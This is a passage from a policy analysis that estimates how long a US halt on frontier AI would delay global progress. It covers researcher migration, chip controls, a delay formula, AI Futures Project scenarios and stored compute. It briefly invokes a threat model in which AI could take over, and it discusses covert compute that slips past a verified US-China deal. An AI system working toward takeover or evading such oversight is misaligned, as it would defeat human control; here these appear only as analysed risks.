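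Experience abroad was more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, because a researcher can spend a year at a foreign university without earning a degree there.

The update also finds that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. It presents this as a failure of American retention, but the evidence is weak because a sample of people who had all written papers with a Chinese company was bound to include many who had returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang's group is a much better guide to how many leave the United States.

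### What a halt would change

Researchers may be less likely to stay in the United States during a halt than they were over the past six years, because those who stayed could do frontier work there and a halt would remove that reason to stay. A halt could also force some researchers to leave. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, normally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country. Stan notes that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which would make companies outside AI less willing to hire such workers from abroad.

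Much would depend on whether companies kept their researchers. If commercial services continued, companies could afford to keep them working on safety, products or cheaper ways to run existing models. The US government could also extend the visas of foreign staff at very little cost.

Researchers who did want to leave could consider China, which has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's Qiming Plan pays returning researchers over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year and helps with housing. That is far below what leading American AI companies pay, though Chinese AI companies are also giving shares to their engineers. Some returnees who spoke to The Economist complained of long hours and fierce competition, but thought the jobs and being near their families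 made up for it.

These attractions mainly draw people from China, who already speak the language. China has hired few foreigners despite its incentives, so an American or Indian researcher would be more likely to look for work in Europe, Canada or Singapore, where potential employers have much less compute.

Security rules would discourage some moves. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) describes how national security reviews and scrutiny of travel now complicate what used to be ordinary career choices. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A researcher who joined a Chinese frontier company might therefore find it hard to leave the country, a serious concern for someone with family in California. American law already forbids taking a former employer's code or weights.

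### Could the order follow them?

A US-only halt would not automatically stop an American citizen from working for Mistral in Paris, but the US government could extend it to citizens abroad under the nationality principle. It did this for chipmaking in October 2022, when the Commerce Department barred "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents, from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and some Chinese chip companies took American staff off the affected work.

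A similar rule for frontier AI could work well against people who wanted to keep their American passports. But the people most likely to move to China are the hardest for American law to bind. The rule would not restrain a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa who went home, and a permanent resident could escape it by giving up residency.

Stem cell research is the usual precedent for scientists leaving a country because of restrictions. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in Britain that year, though he had announced his plans before the decision. There was no mass departure, but scientists had a legal and well-funded way to continue at home. The policy did not restrict private or state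 money, and in 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for the field. A halt would leave AI researchers no such alternative, so they might be more likely to leave than stem cell scientists were. They would also find it harder to resume their work abroad, because frontier AI research requires tens of thousands of chips rather than just a laboratory.

### How much the movers would add

According to the Carnegie figures, 57% of NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in China, and 31% of those now work elsewhere. If the sample is typical of the conference, that is about 4,500 people, compared with about 10,400 authors working in China. If a halt led a quarter of the 4,500 to return to China, the number of authors working there would grow by 11%. A quarter is about twice the share of Sheehan and Zhuang's group that left the United States in six years.

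A simple model of research can turn this into speed:

research speed ∝ researchers^a × compute^(1−a).

Parrack's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute corresponds to a = 0.5, where a is the exponent on workforce size. An 11% larger workforce would then make Chinese research about 5% faster and shorten a one-year catch-up by less than three weeks. If AI systems did more of the work, so that chips replaced people and a fell to 0.2, research would be only 2% faster and the catch-up about a week shorter.

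The evidence from China also suggests that a lack of researchers is not its main constraint. China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States by both 2025 counts, yet Stanford HAI lists 30 notable Chinese models for that year against 50 American ones, and the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by months.

A country with few AI researchers could gain proportionally more from the same number of arrivals. According to data from The Economist, republished by the bank MUFG, 1,810 lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in the United States, 2,152 in China and 103 in France. If 5% of those in the United States, about 90 people, moved to France, the French total would nearly double. If they moved to China instead, its total would rise by only 4%.

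The model treats researchers as interchangeable, but Yang's career shows they are not. Someone who has run large training jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic knows which methods failed and how to fix a run that goes wrong, and little of this knowledge is in papers. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls it "the tacit layer" and says it stops moving when people do. A dozen such people could be worth more to Moonshot than a thousand ordinary authors, because they would save the company months of experiments it can't easily afford.

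Like other help from American companies, though, that knowledge would be of little use beyond the frontier as it stood when the halt began. AI systems could make the judgement that researchers still supply more valuable for a time, since one good researcher can direct many automated experiments. But those experiments would need compute, and a researcher who moved to China or France would have much less of it than they had in the United States before the halt.

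## How long a halt would delay global progress

Chip controls, better algorithms, distillation and migration all affect the delay by changing how fast the remaining developers improve their models. We can calculate the delay from that speed with a short formula.

### The delay formula

Suppose American developers stop at some score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they had carried on at v_US points a year, they would have reached a capability D points higher after D/v_US years. The best developer outside the halt starts G points below the old frontier, so it has to gain G + D points, at v_F points a year. The delay is the difference between the two times:

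delay = (G + D)/v_F − D/v_US.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 162, so the gap, G, is 12 points. A capability at 202 is 28 points above the frontier. American developers would reach it in two years at 14 points a year, the average pace since September 2024. If Chinese developers also gain 14 points a year, they would take about 2.9 years to gain the 40 points they need, and a halt would delay the capability by about 10 months. If they gain only 7 points a year, they would take 5.7 years, and the delay would be about 3.7 years.

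This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The frontier moved faster than 14 points a year in late 2026, with the record rising from 161.7 on 23 April to 174 on 9 November, a rate of about 22 points a year. At that rate, a 12-point gap equals six and a half months, close to the lag measured from release dates. If American developers would otherwise have kept gaining 22 points a year, a halt would delay reaching 202 by six and a half months with China progressing at the same rate, and by 2.4 years with China at half that rate. Half a year of unusually fast progress is a weak basis for projecting several years ahead, so the calculations below use 14 points a year.

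This table gives the delay in months for different Chinese speeds.

| Chinese speed, points a year | Just above the old frontier | 14 points above | 28 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| 7 | 21 | 33 | 45 |
| 4 | 36 | 66 | 96 |

The delay equals the present lag only in the top row. Being wrong about whether China is four or eight months behind would change the delay much less than being wrong about China's speed. If the gap, G, were 15 points instead of 12, the delay at 7 points a year would be five months longer, whereas a fall in China's speed from 14 points a year to 7 adds almost three years.

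The formula assumes that the halt continues until the follower reaches the capability in question. If the United States resumes earlier, at its old pace, the delay can't be longer than the halt. If it resumes as soon as China catches up, as Lifland and colleagues expect it would, every later capability is delayed by however long China took. The first column of delays in the table shows these figures.

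### How fast China would go without the United States

The best Chinese score rose 16 points, from 146 in November 2025 to 162 in October 2026. That was slightly faster than the American average, but Chinese developers had new American models and methods to learn from throughout.

Two published estimates suggest that the remaining developers would progress at about half the American pace on their own. Lifland and colleagues expect a one-year catch-up time, which implies 5 to 9 points a year. Parrack estimates that the United States has a 1.9-fold advantage in research speed, which implies about 7. The estimates rest on different reasoning, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither is based on observing a follower's progress after the leader stopped.

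Several things could move the speed away from 7 during a halt. The rough estimates of their effects below use Parrack's square-root rule relating compute to research speed.

| Change during the halt | Chinese research speed | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict chip controls | 30% slower | China's compute relative to America's halves by 2027 |
| A tenth of Nvidia's output goes to China | 30% faster | China adds 2.3 million H100-equivalents to about 3.7 million |
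| China pools half its chips in one programme | 25% faster | A leading Chinese laboratory now has about a third of the country's compute |
| China pools all its chips | 75% faster | The same, with no chips left to serve customers |
| A quarter of China-trained researchers abroad return | 5% faster | Researchers are interchangeable |

The figure for strict controls comes from Rhodium Group, which finds that enforcement would widen the compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. The table has no row for state funding because money helps mainly by buying chips, and a Chinese programme could buy many more only if someone was willing to sell them. The Chinese government might contribute most by ordering companies to share the chips and results they already have.

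Losing American help would slow China most after it passed the frontier as it stood when the halt began. Using a single average speed therefore probably understates China's progress in the first year of the halt and overstates it in later years.

### What the AI Futures Project's model shows

The AI Futures Project uses a numerical model of AI progress to compare policies. In the model, researchers, AI systems and experiments produce better methods. Those methods and more training compute produce more capable AI, which in turn speeds up the research. A user can impose a policy from a chosen date and see how much later AI reaches various milestones.

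Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

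In the model, delaying a pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued had a much smaller effect. It put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. All these results are medians of wide distributions.

Outside users of the project's model got similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each successive model, and each late model delays the next. The total delay is still modest because companies continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

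American companies keep doing research in every run, so none of these figures estimates the effect of a halt. Scaling them up would give absurd answers. If a six-week pause in pretraining delays progress by two to three days, a year's pause at the same rate would delay it by less than four weeks. A halt would also stop the research, and the date of the next advance would then depend on a foreign developer.

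The AI Futures Project has also compared broader strategies. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement by Lifland estimates how long the dangerous period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that could take over would last under each alternative. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises Lifland's median estimates, which assume that the United States tries each plan from early 2029.

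| Plan | Length of the period | Gain over racing |
|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | none |
| C: the leading company slows itself | 1.1 years | about a month |
| C+: domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| B: sabotage China by cyber means and slow down | 2 years | 1 year |
| B: sabotage China physically as well | 3 years | 2 years |
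| A: verified deal with China | 6 years | 5 years |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers. They also measure the length of one period, not the delay to a given capability, and none of the plans has the United States stop while China carries on. Plan B comes closest, since the United States uses its lead to go slowly, but it gains that lead by attacking Chinese projects, at a high risk of war. The ordering is still useful. Lifland judges that domestic regulation gains six months and that slowing China by force gains two to four times as much.

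### Four kinds of halt

The delay formula converts a range for China's speed into a range of delays for each kind of halt. The ranges are reasoned guesses based on the published estimates and the adjustments above. The last column is the delay to a capability at 202.

| Halt | Chinese speed, points a year | Delay if the US resumes once China catches up | Delay if the halt continues |
|---|---|---|---|
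| US only, exports open | 9 to 14 | 10 to 16 months | 10 months to 2.4 years |
| US only, strict controls | 6 to 9 | 16 to 24 months | 2.4 to 4.7 years |
| Allied, including chip supply | 4 to 7 | 21 to 36 months | 3.7 to 8 years |
| Joined by China | no open competitor | does not apply | 2 to 10 years |

**US only, exports open.** Buying a tenth of Nvidia's output would raise China's speed from 7 points a year to about 9. If China also pooled most of its chips, it might reach 14, matching the frontier's speed before the halt. This case depends heavily on Beijing, which has so far held back most imports of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy. China could even reach 20 points a year. It would then get to 202 on the same day the Americans would have without the halt, and the halt would have delayed only the capabilities before that.

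If only the US halts and controls are strict, a 30% cut lowers Chinese developers' speed from 7 points a year to about 5. Pooling half of China's chips would raise it to 6, and pooling all of them would raise it to 9. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month American lead by 2028 provides a rough check. For a six-month lead to grow that much by the end of 2028, with American companies still at work, Chinese developers would have to move at between a quarter and three quarters of the American pace, or 3.5 to 10.5 points a year. That wide range includes 6 to 9. But Ahmed suggests that measures like these would produce a lag of nine months at most.

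The catch-up times for a US-only halt are mostly longer than the one year Lifland and colleagues estimated in August. The gap in scores has grown from about five points when Kimi K3 came out in July to 12 now. If the recent American pace of 22 points a year is the right one, and Chinese speeds are proportionally higher, every delay in the first three rows shrinks by about a third.

**Allied, including chip supply.** In the earlier catch-up example, a follower got 60% of its gains in effective compute from better methods and the rest from new chips. Without new chips, a speed of 6 to 9 would fall to roughly 4 to 5. The top of the range is 7 because China would still make some of its own chips, and because a cut in supply takes most of a year to affect operating compute. Given that lag, a one-year allied halt would gain little over a US-only halt with strict controls. A longer allied halt would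 gain more, provided the allies stay united and China has not replaced the missing memory and tools. If Chinese chip production by 2030 matched Rhodium Group's strong case, the upper ends of this range and the previous one would be very unlikely.

**If China joins the halt**, the formula matters less, because the closest competitors have stopped too and the delay depends mainly on how long the agreement lasts. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the biggest risk is that a deal moves too slowly and collapses. He points out that the START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Two years is a reasonable low estimate for an agreement that fails early.

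The upper figure rests on two scenarios in *AI 2040*. In the first, a deal that pauses training and then allows slow, public research delays superintelligence by ten years. The second, Plan S, is an indefinite halt in which covert work continues at a tenth of the old speed or less. According to the report, this halt might collapse within a decade or so. If it collapsed after ten years, covert work at a tenth of the old speed would have produced one year's progress. A capability that was two years away when the halt began would then take another year of open racing and arrive after 11 years instead of two, a delay of nine years.

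Cheating could shorten the delay. In the scenario, inspectors establish that neither side is hiding more than about 1% of AI compute, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would succeed at under 10%. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat, because signing would slow the United States whether or not the covert project worked. This is a good argument that China might cheat, but it doesn't change what the hidden chips could do. Alexander reports a calculation that it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the roughly 1.5% of compute that might escape tracking.

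A halt could also miss developers in third countries. If France stayed out, Mistral would start about 20 points behind. Even if it gained 7 points a year, which would be fast for a company with so little compute and no stronger models to learn from, it would reach 202 almost five years late.

The United States might also halt alone first to start negotiations. The talks would then have to succeed within the 10 to 24 months before China caught up, or the United States would have to choose between resuming and falling behind. *AI 2040* allows most of a year for the deal alone, after an offer that China accepts.

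### If AI systems take over the research

Every figure so far assumes that the frontier would have kept advancing at a steady pace, but the AI Futures Project expects it to accelerate. In the scenario *AI 2040* describes if the United States races, AI fully automates coding in 2030. AI research then runs at five times today's speed, at 25 times a few months later, and at 250 times by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told a Senate subcommittee in September that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. A halt starting in 2027 could therefore cover the period when the acceleration would have happened.

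The effect of acceleration on the delay depends on whether developers outside the halt can speed up too. Suppose research doubles in speed once models score 14 points above the old frontier. American developers would have gained 28 points in 18 months, taking 12 months for the first 14 and six for the next 14. A Chinese developer that starts at 14 points a year and doubles its speed at the same score needs about 28 months to reach the same level, so it is still 10 months late. If it has too few chips to speed up, it needs 34 months and is 16 months late.

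Much therefore depends on whether a country with fewer chips gets the full benefit. Parrack's argument implies that it would not, because chips would do the work of researchers. If research speed rose with compute to the power of 0.8 instead of 0.5, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute would work at 37% of the American speed instead of 53%, and the delay at 202 would rise from 3.3 years to 5.8. The effect of a halt would then last longer against China as AI came closer to doing its own research.

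American models could cancel part of this effect. If American companies kept serving customers during the halt, a Chinese developer could get the speed-up early by using Fable 5.2 for its research while its own models were still 12 points worse. A government that wanted the longest possible delay would have to restrict that use too, which would be hard to enforce and would cost American companies revenue.

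A delay of a given length also holds back more capability when progress is faster. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, who wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". On the project's racing timeline, ten months is most of the time from AI that automates coding to superintelligence. At the 2025 pace, ten months of progress added about 12 points on the index, less than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

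### Chips stored up during a halt

Lifland and colleagues accept a version of the argument that the leaders would quickly make up lost ground after a halt. They use the term "dry tinder" for compute that an agreement keeps out of AI research, because it could enable a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

If American companies kept buying chips at the recent rate through a two-year halt, they would restart with nearly seven times the compute. By the square-root rule, their research would then run 2.6 times as fast as before, and they would make two years of ordinary progress in about nine months. A capability they would have reached in two years without the halt would instead take two years and nine months, a delay of nine months rather than 24.

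That estimate is probably too low, because the advantage would fade as companies reached capability levels where that much compute is normal. If it faded in step with their progress, the delay would be about a year, though advances just beyond the old frontier would still come almost two years late. Stored chips therefore shorten the delay most for the more distant capabilities, which a slow follower delays most.

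Practical limits would also slow the companies. Most of the new chips would be serving customers, who would have to give them up before the companies could use them for AI development. A large training run takes months no matter how many researchers are available, and some experiments can't start until others finish.

The government could also slow the restart. Kokotajlo cited estimates that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research. Suppose Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on that share applied after a two-year halt. The companies would still have about twice their old research compute and would move 1.4 times as fast, so two years' progress would take 17 months. That delay would be much closer to the length of the halt.

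A long agreement with China would have to deal with far more chips. In *AI 2040* the world's stock reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, over a thousand times the likely total at the end of 2026. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them, so a government that broke the deal would lose its chips. China would build in Canada and America in Mongolia. Lifland and colleagues consider this less important for a domestic slowdown, which would end sooner. Buying fewer chips or destroying some of them would be simpler, but would greatly harm everyone who uses AI.

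After a US-only halt, though, stored chips would also help American companies catch up if China had taken the lead. If China had gained 14 points a year through a two-year halt, it would be 16 points ahead. American companies that restarted at 2.6 times their old speed would gain about 36 points a year and catch up in roughly nine months. If China had gained 7 points a year, it would be only two points ahead, and they would catch up in about a month. A government that limited chip purchases to prevent a burst of progress would lose much of this ability to catch up, which may be why people who fear a Chinese lead and people who fear a fast takeoff want different rules for stored chips.
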